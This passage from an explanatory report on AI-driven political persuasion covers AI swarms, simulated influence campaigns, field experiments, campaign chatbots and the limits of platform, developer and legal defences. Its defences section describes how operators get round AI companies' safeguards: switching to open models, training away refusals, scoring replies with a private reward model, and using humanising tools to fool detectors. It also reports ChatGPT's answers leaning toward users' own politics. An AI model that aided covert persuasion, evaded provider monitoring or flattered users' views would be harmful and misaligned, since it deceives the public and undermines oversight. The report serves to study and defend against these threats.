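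A high rating also isn't evidence of persuasion, since people can hear a broadcast and disbelieve it. An operation that does persuade someone can still get a low rating. If the fake activist had persuaded one influential Iranian to change sides, the operation would still have been rated Two, because a private conversation does not spread.

### The argument about AI swarms

The operations so far still depended heavily on people. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, and his co-authors worry about what happens when they no longer do. An "AI swarm", in their sense, is a group of AI agents that control social media accounts, keep stable identities and memories, and work towards a shared goal. Olejnik and colleagues, who include Schroeder, set out the argument roughly as follows:

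1. Language models can write fluent, varied text in the style of any community, at low cost.
2. With memory, tools and accounts, they can maintain many false identities for a long time.
3. The agents can coordinate, watch how people respond and adapt, while each account still looks like an ordinary user.
4. Together they can make a view seem widely held when it isn't, and nobody can detect this by examining one post or one account.
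5. Democratic debate suffers, because people can no longer tell what their fellow citizens think.

The documented operations are good evidence for the first two steps and for part of the third. Operators were already using Claude in 2025 to decide what a hundred personas should do, and the MEK-linked operators used a shared agent with long-term memory. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* reports on a New York Times investigation into groups in China, Iran and Israel that released thousands of autonomous bots on social media, using open-source AI.

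The argument relies more on simulation where it concerns large numbers of agents that adapt to feedback over a whole campaign. The last two steps require evidence about real people, which simulations can't supply. Readers may not notice the false majority, or may discount what strangers write online. They may also become so suspicious that they ignore real majorities, which would harm debate even if the swarm persuaded nobody.

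### What a simulated campaign can show

Olejnik and colleagues built a simulator called *IO Factory*, which is also the title of their paper. In its main runs, 10,000 simulated civilians shared an imitation social network with 1,000 operator accounts. A hidden manager guided the operators through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, chose the actions and wrote the posts. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and compared every run with a matching one that had no operators.

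Each civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude, such as trust in Russia. When a civilian saw a relevant post, the simulator changed the score according to a fixed rule:

*change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × confidence*

The model rated the post's persuasiveness and direction, and gave a confidence level for that rating. The repetition weight made a post count for less each time the same person saw it. The researchers set the update rate, which determined how far any attitude moved.

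If persuasiveness is 0.5, trust 0.6, the civilian's weight 1, the repetition weight 1, the update rate 0.1 and confidence 0.8, a post that favours Russia raises the score by 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.024. Changing the update rate to 0.2, with no change in real people, would double the increase to 0.048.

Compared with the runs without operators, support for eating insects rose by 0.132 and trust in Russia by 0.130. In a separate campaign, trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. All three differences were statistically significant (P < 0.001), so the simulator would be unlikely to produce them by chance, but this is not evidence that its update rule is realistic. The same model also wrote the propaganda and judged how persuasive it was. In an earlier experiment, simulated readers shifted their views when real people barely changed theirs, and here a formula determines the simulated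 shift.

The simulated operation was also very large relative to its audience, with one operator for every ten civilians. The Malaysian platform had about 1,000 fake accounts too, but its operators had loaded millions of voter records into it.

Simulations like this are more useful for studying how a campaign works than for predicting its effect. Because the researchers know which accounts belong to the operators, they can follow a post from the manager's instructions to the people who saw it, which outsiders can rarely do on a real platform. They could use these records to test methods for finding coordinated accounts, or to see which assumptions a forecast depends on. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They also ran the system with 100,000 civilians, mainly to show that it could run at that scale.

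### Have the exposed operations failed?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the record of AI propaganda should calm people who fear it. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above Two on the Breakout Scale. Many operators used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli reasons that if governments with money and few scruples can't get an audience, persuasiveness in trials must not carry over to social media.

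The 2026 ratings are somewhat higher, but they hardly overturn this conclusion. A stronger objection is that investigators may catch mainly the clumsiest operators. If there were 50 clumsy operations and 50 skilled ones, and investigators exposed 80% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the skilled ones, they would publish 40 clumsy cases and five skilled ones. Skilled operations would then make up a ninth of the published cases, despite being half of all operations.

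Some of the exposed operators were careless. The Iranian state users used foreign phone numbers as cover but told Claude which institutions they worked for. The fake institute referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently a bad machine translation of "traffic-light coalition" from a Slavic language.

More careful operators can avoid American AI companies by running an open model on their own computers, where no company sees the prompts. OpenAI reports that a Chinese strategy for covert operations favours this approach. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic has seen some users move to open-source models after its safeguards hindered them.

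But selection can also make influence operations look more effective than they usually are. Anthropic published the cases it considered most notable and novel, not a typical sample, and most of those still found little genuine audience. In some of them, Anthropic intervened before the operators could build one, so their failure is weak evidence of what they would have achieved. GoLaxy came to light through its documents rather than through careless posting, and nobody has yet shown that it changed opinions either. Researchers discussing the case on Lawfare called measuring effectiveness a fundamental difficulty.

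Some influence operations may have gone undetected, which is a reason for uncertainty but not evidence that any of them succeeded. Tailored private messages are harder for outsiders to detect than faked agreement, which has to be posted where many people will see it. Anthropic learned of the false activist through its own investigation of Claude accounts. If the operators had used an open model, his contacts might have been the only people outside the operation in a position to notice.

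## How much persuasion survives outside experiments

The exposed influence operations had no control groups, but Kalla's experiment with a stealth chatbot did.

### Eight weeks with a stealth chatbot

In a field experiment released in November 2026, Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

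Eight weeks with the stealth chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes/no question about the policy, the stealth chatbot shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Chen and colleagues found a similar shift of 20.3 points when chatbots argued about immigration, so Kalla's participants don't seem to have been unusually hard to persuade.

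The stealth chatbot may even have had no effect. If the three groups were the same size, and first and last answers correlated at 0.8, as assumed earlier, the 95% interval for the effect would run from about −0.02 to 0.09 standard deviations. The top of that range is only a quarter of the effect of one open conversation.

The average covers everyone who had the stealth chatbot, including people who never raised the subject. If the subject came up for one person in ten, and the chatbot moved those people by 0.34 standard deviations, the average would still be 0.034. A small average can therefore mean that hidden arguments are weak or that the chatbot seldom had a chance to make them. Timing may also matter, because the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade than any effect the stealth chatbot had in the first weeks.

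Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is reasonable for assistants that people use for their own purposes, but it is harder to apply to replies in public threads, where the person receiving the reply has already raised the subject by posting about it.

Posters on r/ChangeMyView have also asked for counterarguments, which puts them closer to Kalla's open conversation. The woman on the town forum hadn't asked for any, so her case probably falls in between. Kalla's experiment did not compare personalised arguments with generic ones, so it can't show whether a profile would have helped.

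### AI texts to voters

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms tried a more direct approach by texting voters and hoping they would talk to a chatbot. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes language models that campaigns load with approved material and that can hold thousands of text conversations in a day. Campaigns use them to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one despite describing himself as "personally pretty against AI".

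One campaign said that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted had responded, according to a CBS report cited by Tadepalli. Of those, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. The response rate is not an average for the midterms, and it does not measure persuasion, because a response may be a serious question, an insult or a request to stop.

Most figures from other campaigns are of a similar size. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election, a group supporting the candidate Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) responded, the group told Wisconsin Public Radio. The group openly identified the sender as "a virtual assistant". Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, relays that only 73 of 8,000 people, a similar share, were willing to talk politics with an AI.

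A texting firm gave a higher estimate in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), saying that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. In the same report, 2.5 million texts led to 20,000–30,000 conversations, or about 1%. The two rates may differ because campaigns text some people more than once or because not every reply becomes a conversation. Firms that sell the service also have a reason to quote the higher rate.

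Some of these bots imitate the candidate's way of speaking, and NPR reports that campaigns shape later messages using what voters tell the bots. Even conversations that persuade nobody can therefore supply the personal details needed to tailor a message. The bots would not need much effect to outperform ordinary campaign texts. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports on research into whether those texts get people to vote, which is different from changing whom or what they support.

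### From people contacted to people persuaded

A rough calculation shows how much the response rate matters. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people about a policy, 1.7% of them reply, and each conversation has the effect of Kalla's open one:

- People who reply: 100,000 × 0.017 = 1,700
- Extra supporters: 1,700 × 0.21 = 357

In the large British experiments, personalisation accounted for 0.43 points of the average 9.4-point effect, or about 4.6%. If its share were the same here, it would account for about 16 of the 357 people.

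These inputs come from different settings. The response rate comes from one American campaign's texts, and the 21 points come from people who had joined a study. The share for personalisation comes from British participants' answers on a 0 to 100 scale, not a yes/no question. The calculation also assumes that everyone who replies has a full conversation. The table shows the result under other assumptions about how many people do.

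| Assumption | People in a full conversation | Extra supporters | Due to personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% reply and all stay | 1,700 | 357 | 16 |
| 1.7% reply and 10–20% of them stay | 170–340 | 36–71 | 2–3 |
| 0.9% reply, as in Wisconsin, and all stay | about 910 | 191 | 9 |
| 5–10% reply, as the texting firm said, and all stay | 5,000–10,000 | 1,050–2,100 | 48–96 |

The people who reply may also be easier or harder to persuade than people in a study. Some will already support the candidate, and others will reply only to argue. Much of any shift in views would probably fade before an election a month away, as it did in the British experiments.

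Personalisation might help more with getting people to reply than with persuading them once they do. If a tailored opening text raised the response rate from 1.7% to 2.0%, another 300 people would reply and 63 of them would change their answer, about four times the 16 people in the original calculation. The trials of tailored conversations could not detect this benefit because their participants had already agreed to take part. A campaign could test it cheaply by randomly sending some voters a tailored opening and others a generic one.

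### When ChatGPT remembers its user

People who ask a chatbot about an election are already paying attention to it. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Princeton-based Algorithms+Elections Project, reports that surveys find between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the question is asked. The project tested whether ChatGPT answers these users differently when it can draw on their earlier conversations.

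The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the midterms. A browser extension sent ChatGPT the same political questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3, favouring the Democratic side, to +3, favouring the Republican side. The models were not shown which answers used memory.

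With memory on, ChatGPT's answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's own side. Because its answers to the same question vary even without memory, the researchers also measured that variation. Answers with and without memory differed from each other by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did (roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale). ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers about how to vote. Most of the lean seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

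Two of the published examples show that the same average can include very different changes. With memory off, ChatGPT gave a neutral answer to a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. With memory on, it recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who asked about drug prices got an answer that favoured the Democrats with memory off and a neutral one with it on. Both answers moved towards the user's side, but only the Michigan one became more partisan.

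The results are preliminary, and the sample is small and limited to people who agreed to install the extension. Turning memory off doesn't remove all personal information, since a model often still has access to a user's name and approximate location, so the comparison may miss some of the tailoring. The audit's standard deviations describe differences between answers, so they can't be compared with Kalla's, which describe changes in people's attitudes. The researchers did not measure whether the answers affected anyone's views.

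This political lean could have appeared without anyone at OpenAI intending it. A system designed to be helpful may stress what a person has shown interest in before. ChatGPT's memory tended to move its answers towards the user's present view, whereas a campaign tailors its arguments to change that view. In the smaller trial by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, chatbots also drifted towards the views of the people they were debating.

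Confirming people's views could still have political consequences. It might make them more certain or less likely to come across a good opposing argument. It might also encourage them to act, since the extra signatures in the petition experiments came mainly from people who already supported the petition. If Democrats and Republicans each became slightly more committed, the effects could largely cancel out in vote totals while the two sides moved further apart. Measuring these effects would require randomly turning memory on or off for many users and following their opinions and actions for months.

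### Is attention the real limit?

Sceptics accept that AI can persuade people who are listening, but doubt that it can get many people to listen. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that winning attention is harder. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) also separates receiving a message from accepting it.

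Their cost estimates support this view. Simon reports that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter cost $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. That saving is worthwhile for a campaign but small considering how little it costs to generate the text. A better model would reduce the cost much further only if it also made people easier to reach.

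Tadepalli calls the trials "easy-mode" persuasion because participants volunteer their attention for long conversations and tend to trust the AI by default. Their willingness to take part also suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. Response rates to campaign texts are good evidence for the point about attention. The point about weak beliefs is less certain, because the conspiracy experiments also shifted the views of people who had said they believed a theory, although those people had agreed to discuss it.

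People may also find an AI convincing without acting on what it tells them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided about a donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the AI more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but decisions did not differ between the groups. By contrast, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI raised donations well above those in a neutral chat. Their AI was trying to raise money, while an adviser may persuade some people to give and others not to, which would leave the average unchanged.

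In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) places AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. This is lower than the trials alone would suggest. Linch defines persuasion broadly, including building relationships, seizing attention and shaping what whole groups believe, and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to results from contrived experiments, such as the donation experiment, which involved only fractions of a pound.

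Linch also gives reasons why trials might understate how persuasive AI can be. Researchers face ethical limits that a malicious persuader would ignore, and they often test outdated models. Linch considers the covert Reddit experiment more realistic because it had fewer ethical limits. Its replies won deltas from people who had not joined a study, which is some evidence that AI persuasion works outside one. But those people had invited replies, so the experiment avoided much of the attention problem too.

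### Bystanders and repeated contact

A public reply can reach people who never answer it. Suppose a reply has a 21% chance of changing the poster's mind and a 1% chance of changing the mind of each of 200 silent readers. On average, it would persuade 0.21 posters and two silent readers, so most of its effect would be invisible in the thread. Response rates to private texts therefore cannot set a limit on what public replies achieve. However, the 1% is only an assumption, and silent readers may also read good replies from the other side.

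However, a reply that suits the poster's age, politics and worries will suit many other readers badly. The donation appeals described earlier did worse than generic ones when they were written for the wrong kind of person, so someone who wants to influence the whole thread may do better with a generic reply.

Small effects might also add up over repeated contact. The most direct test of this is Kalla's experiment, in which eight weeks of hidden persuasion had very little cumulative effect. It did not test open persuasion. Repeated open conversations could build on one another, or people could tire of them and stop replying, so much would again depend on whether people wanted to give them their attention.

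### Can election results settle the question?

A small effect can still decide a close election. If a voter switches from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by two votes. In a district where 300,000 people vote, the margin would therefore change by 714 votes, or 0.24 percentage points, if all 357 people in the earlier calculation switched. The 16 switches due to personalisation would change it by 32 votes. Both figures are probably too high, because people are likely to change their view on a single policy more easily than their choice of candidate, and the opposing campaign can send texts too.

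Opinion polls would not detect such a shift. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 6 points on the lead between two candidates, roughly 25 times the change in this example. Averaging many polls reduces random error but not errors they share.

Tadepalli nevertheless argues that the midterm results are evidence against AI persuasion. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had worked, Tadepalli reasons, voters should have swung late towards the Republicans, and the polls would have missed part of that swing. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

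This argument has several weaknesses. First, a video advertisement with a synthetic voice or image can't answer a viewer's objections, so we could infer little from its failure about conversations or forum replies. Republicans might also have spent the same money on ordinary advertisements, in which case the AI-generated ones should be compared with those, not with no advertising.

Polls also include people whom a campaign has already persuaded. If an advertisement changed someone's mind in September, that person could report the new preference to a pollster in October, and the result would match the polls. Advertisements would make a party beat its polling only if they changed minds after the final polls or among people whom pollsters failed to reach. No one can observe how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. They might have lost by more, especially if campaigns spent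 most where they were in trouble.

The same reasoning could support the opposite conclusion, that chatbots worked, because the Democrats beat the polls by four points. Parsi, a Democrat, used AI texts, and so did the group backing Taylor in Wisconsin, which had previously supported Democratic-aligned judges. But with response rates around 1%, the texts are very unlikely to explain the four points, and polling errors have many other possible causes.

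The results make it less plausible that AI-generated advertisements moved most voters by 10 or 20 points, as chatbots move people in trials, because the party that bought nearly all of them would then probably not have lost so badly. But the results can't show whether the advertisements had an effect of half a point or none, or what personalisation added.

Campaigns could answer the question much better with their own lists. A group like the one in Wisconsin could take the 10,000 people who reply and randomly assign each to a persuasive chatbot or to one that only answers practical questions about voting, then survey them all about the issue. If they all answered, the group could reliably detect a difference of about 3 percentage points, so an effect close to 21 points would be obvious. Measuring the effect on everyone contacted is far harder, because detecting 357 extra supporters per 100,000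 people would take survey answers from about 300,000 people who got the texts and as many who didn't.

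## Defences and their limits

To send a tailored reply, someone has to read the target's old posts, get a model to write the text and post it where the target will see it. Platforms, AI companies and lawmakers have put obstacles in the way of these steps, and researchers have tested labels and warnings for people who read the replies. Most of the obstacles work best against bulk copying, spam and paid advertising, and one careful person with one account can avoid nearly all of them.

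### Access to posting histories

Reddit has been closing the routes that outside programs use to copy its users' posts. On 13 November 2026 it shut down its RSS feeds, which let people follow new posts in a separate reader. *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company blamed scraping, the automated copying of web pages. In March 2027 Reddit will also end public access to its API, the interface through which outside programs fetch posts. Developers can move their apps to a platform that Reddit controls.

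Reddit's website is becoming harder to read without an account. Fischer (2026) reports in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* that Reddit will first test a fully logged-in site outside the United States. People who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the page they came for. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave advertising as one reason for the change, because the company can target advertisements better at people who log in. In *Reddit Blamed Scrapers for Killing RSS*, Downes (2026) thinks Reddit is using scraping as an excuse and that its real motive is money.

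Whatever the motive, the changes should make it harder to copy millions of histories at once. But a persuader needs only one person's history, and anyone with an ordinary account can still read it. The covert Reddit experiment used at most each poster's last 100 posts and comments. The changes also don't affect copies that scrapers have already made.

Reddit users can protect themselves a little by hiding posts and comments from their profile page. Neowin's *You can now hide your Reddit posts and comments from your profile* explains that users can make this choice for each community, so someone could hide their posts about illness but leave those about gardening visible. Hidden posts and comments remain visible in the threads where they were written. After someone posts or comments in a community, its moderators can still see that person's full public history for up to 28 days.

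When a stranger on Reddit hides their post history, a reader who doubts that they are really a nurse can no longer check the claim against their older posts. Moderators quoted in PPC Land's *Reddit profile privacy feature enables bot farms to conceal spam operations* complain that bot farms use the setting too. One of them wanted Reddit to restrict the setting to accounts at least a year old.

Restricting access to people's histories mainly protects their privacy, because a model without that access could still write a generic reply that was probably almost as persuasive as a personalised one.

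### What AI developers forbid and test

The big AI companies all restrict political manipulation. According to Jaidka and Ahmed's summary, OpenAI's usage policies restrict disinformation and false online engagement, and require that people be told when they are dealing with an automated system. The October 2025 version also bans political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic loosened a similar ban in September 2025, and its policy now focuses on deception, disruption of democratic processes and voter targeting. Google forbids deceptive impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes.

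The companies differ more in what they test before releasing a model. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. That September, Google added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities in its Frontier Safety Framework. The trial of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people, described earlier, is one way to test for it. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy left out persuasion on the grounds that nobody yet understood it well enough.

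There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's choice. The same ability can help a model mislead voters or talk someone out of a conspiracy theory, so the harm depends on how it is used. The available tests also rank frontier models so inconsistently that a threshold based on any one test would be close to arbitrary. But policing use works only if the company can recognise misuse, and a request for help answering a forum post looks like ordinary writing help. People can also lie to the model, as the Zurich researchers did when they told it the Reddit users had consented.

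Open models weaken these limits further, because no company can monitor their use and users can train away their refusals. An open model may argue less well than the best commercial ones, but training can make up part of the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training models for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, a larger effect than that of increasing model size. Using a reward model to choose replies also made open models more persuasive.

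An operator can also use a reward model to get around a commercial company's rules. Suppose the operator asks the company's model for twelve polite replies to the same post, scores them with a separate reward model, and posts the highest-scoring one. The company sees only a request for twelve polite replies, because the operator does the scoring, and uses any profile of the reader, on a computer the company can't inspect. To train the reward model, the operator needs many examples of replies that did and did not persuade, and thousands are public on r/ChangeMyView. Judging by Park and colleagues' results, however, the reward model's scores would probably be only moderately accurate.

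### Bot labels and proof of being human

Reddit began labelling the profiles of automated accounts on 31 March 2026. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* describes an "App" label for registered bots and a check that may require accounts behaving suspiciously to confirm that a person is behind them. Reddit said it was removing about 100,000 accounts a day. It prefers checks such as passkeys, digital keys on a person's phone or computer that need some human action to use. The company does not want to learn anyone's real name.

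Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non human accounts weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Reddit as saying that checks on whether an account is human "will be rare", and gives posting speed as an example of what might prompt one. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) confirms that in November Reddit still checked only accounts it already suspected. It also puts the price of an upvote at two cents, so faking approval is cheap even where fake accounts cost more.

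Like Reddit, X labels its "good bots", while the Reddit rival Digg shut down because it couldn't control bots, according to poweredbyai.app's *Reddit takes on the bots with new 'human verification' requirements* (2026).

These measures catch careless automation. Reddit's systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments each day, according to *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026). Even before the new checks existed, Reddit hid most of the accounts in the covert experiment, but the rest kept posting for months. The researchers were reading the comments themselves, so a person could have completed a passkey check if Reddit had asked for one.

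A check that an account holder is human can confirm that a person controls the account, but not who wrote the words. A neighbour who pastes a model's reply into the town forum would honestly pass any such check. Reddit lets individual communities decide whether to allow AI-written text, because it regards AI tools as part of how its users communicate. Requiring everyone to prove they are human would do more against a network of thirty accounts than against the neighbour, provided that one person could not pass the check thirty times.

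### Detecting AI-written replies

A community that bans AI-written text has to recognise it, and people are bad at this. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell human-written news from AI-written news, even when the AI was a small open model.

Software does much better on unaltered text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI-written ones. Only 50 of the human texts were Reddit posts, so the true rate of false alarms on such posts could still be as high as 6%. A classifier tested in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) was right at least 85% of the time on replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit, compared with 50% for guessing. It was least accurate on replies from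 X.

An accuracy of 85% is less useful to a moderator than it sounds. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 replies, of which 50 are AI-written, and the detector is right about 85% of each kind:

- AI-written replies it flags: 50 × 0.85 = 42.5
- Human replies it flags: 950 × 0.15 = 142.5
- Share of flagged replies that are AI-written: 42.5 / 185 = 23%

More than three-quarters of the people flagged by the detector would not have used AI. If it flagged only 1% of human replies and caught 85% of AI-written ones, 82% of the flagged replies would be AI-written. The perfect score on 50 Reddit posts can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 6%. At that rate, more than half of the flagged replies would be human even if the detector caught every AI-written one.

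Detectors may also wrongly flag some groups more often than others. An old OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may have been AI-written, but moderators who ban people based on a detector's result should know about it.

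All these figures apply only when nobody is trying to evade detection. For *When Detection Fails* (2025), Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko generated 505,159 social media posts on 11 controversial topics. Detectors could find the posts when their designers had access to the models that wrote them, but did far worse when the writer had fine-tuned a model and kept it private. Commercial "humanising" tools, which reword AI text to disguise it, can be just as effective. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), they caused Pangram to miss more than 96% of AI-written academic abstracts that it had previously caught with near certainty. Abstracts are longer and more formal than forum replies, so the figure may not carry over.

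Detectors also vary in which models they recognise. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used two detectors on 223,775 Reddit comments. One could reliably detect only GPT-4o, while the other could also detect Claude Sonnet 4. Estimates of how much of a forum is AI-written therefore depend partly on which detector is used.

Altering replies to evade detection might make them less persuasive. In the covert Reddit experiment, the fine-tuned model was less persuasive than the unmodified ones, possibly because of the fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have measured how persuasive a reply remains after a humanising tool has rewritten it.

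### Telling readers that a machine wrote it

If platforms can't keep AI-written replies out, they could label them. Two large trials suggest that a label saying only "AI-generated" barely changes how persuasive a message is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96.

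The second trial, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, involved live conversations between 1,500 British adults and GPT-5.6 Terra in July 2026. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. The label gave people little new information, since 98–99% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Readers of a forum reply will usually assume a human wrote it, so Gallegos and colleagues' result is the better guide for forums. Only 31% of their participants without a label thought an AI had written the message.

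Labelling a reply as AI-written might even make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued against people's opinions on everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who were told they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded than those who were told they were talking to a person. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw no point in trying to change it.

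Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, and people may defend their politics harder than their exercise habits. Boissin and colleagues' debunking experiments, described earlier, found no clear advantage when people believed the debunker was an AI. But if people in a public thread did argue back less against replies labelled as AI-written, bystanders might see fewer corrections.

Labels may do more against invented life stories than against arguments from evidence. The messages in Gallegos and colleagues' trial relied on evidence and expert opinion, which can sound convincing from any source. The researchers expect a label to reduce persuasion more when a model writes in a personal, human-sounding way, as in many of the covert Reddit comments. A story about working in a hospital should persuade less once the reader knows that a program wrote it, but this has not been tested.

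### Warning readers about the aim

Telling people what the AI is trying to do has a much larger effect. In the British trial, some participants saw both the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. The chatbot moved their opinions by only 6.3 points, about half as much. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, so campaigns have good reason not to disclose this information voluntarily.

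A general warning may work nearly as well, and it doesn't depend on the persuader's honesty. Orchinik and Rand tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 2026). Before the chat, some participants read four sentences explaining that language models can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 subjects, including immigration, guns and the death penalty, and some participants also learned which side the model would take.

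| Experiment | Warning | Reduction in opinion change, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, 1,992 people | General | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| 15 subjects, 1,216 people | General | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| 15 subjects, 1,216 people | General, plus the model's side | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Orchinik and Rand calculated the percentage reduction separately for each subject and type of appeal, then combined the results to get an overall reduction of 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Combining the results in points instead gave a reduction of 2.06, only about a quarter of the average change of 8.42 points without a warning. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, and the 8.42 figure is very uncertain. The warning clearly helped, but the estimate that it cut the change by about half is less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

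Participants answered immediately after the conversation, so the trial can't show whether the protection lasts or whether people stop noticing the warning after seeing it repeatedly. Their general trust in AI did not fall significantly, but the trial did not test whether they became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A warning that halves the effect of every argument would weaken accurate corrections as much as propaganda.

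The participants also knew they were talking to an AI, so they knew when to apply the warning. Someone reading a reply from a supposed neighbour doesn't know that the warning applies. A forum could show it above every thread, but members might then discount one another's sincere arguments. No participants in these trials were told that a message had been tailored to them, so the trials can't show whether knowing this would make people more resistant.

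### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned purposefully manipulative or deceptive AI techniques, but only where they distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would not cover a truthful reply about turf, even if the writer used a secret profile. It probably wouldn't cover a false one either, because it is hard to show significant harm from one changed opinion about a car park.

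The EU AI Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Organisations that use AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People using AI for personal, non-professional purposes do not have to disclose it.

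A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Advertisers must label political advertisements, name the sponsor and explain how they chose the recipients. They may target people online only with data collected from those people, and only with their explicit consent for this purpose. They may not use profiles based on sensitive data such as political opinions. A profile guessed from someone's old posts would break these rules, but the rules do not cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

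In the United States, state laws on AI in elections mostly concern fake images, audio and video. California's bot law is more relevant to AI-written replies. The version that took effect in 2019 forbids using a bot to deceive people in California about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote or sell something. It defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all automated.

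The table shows how each rule applies to an undisclosed, tailored reply from an unpaid account. In one case the neighbour pastes in the reply herself, and in the other a political campaign runs the account automatically.

| Rule | Neighbour | Campaign's automated account |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: manipulation | Very unlikely to apply | Applies only with significant harm |
| AI Act: telling people they are talking to an AI | Doesn't apply, because the model talks only to her | Probably applies |
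| AI Act: labelling public-interest text | Doesn't apply to personal use | May apply, unless a person reviews the replies |
| EU political advertising rules | Don't apply to personal opinions | Can apply even without payment, if the replies are part of a campaign |
| California's bot law | Doesn't apply, because she posts the reply herself | Applies if the account deceives people to influence a vote |

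The campaign has more duties than the neighbour, but nobody can enforce them without first discovering the account. An operator abroad who already uses false names is unlikely to obey a law that requires a label.

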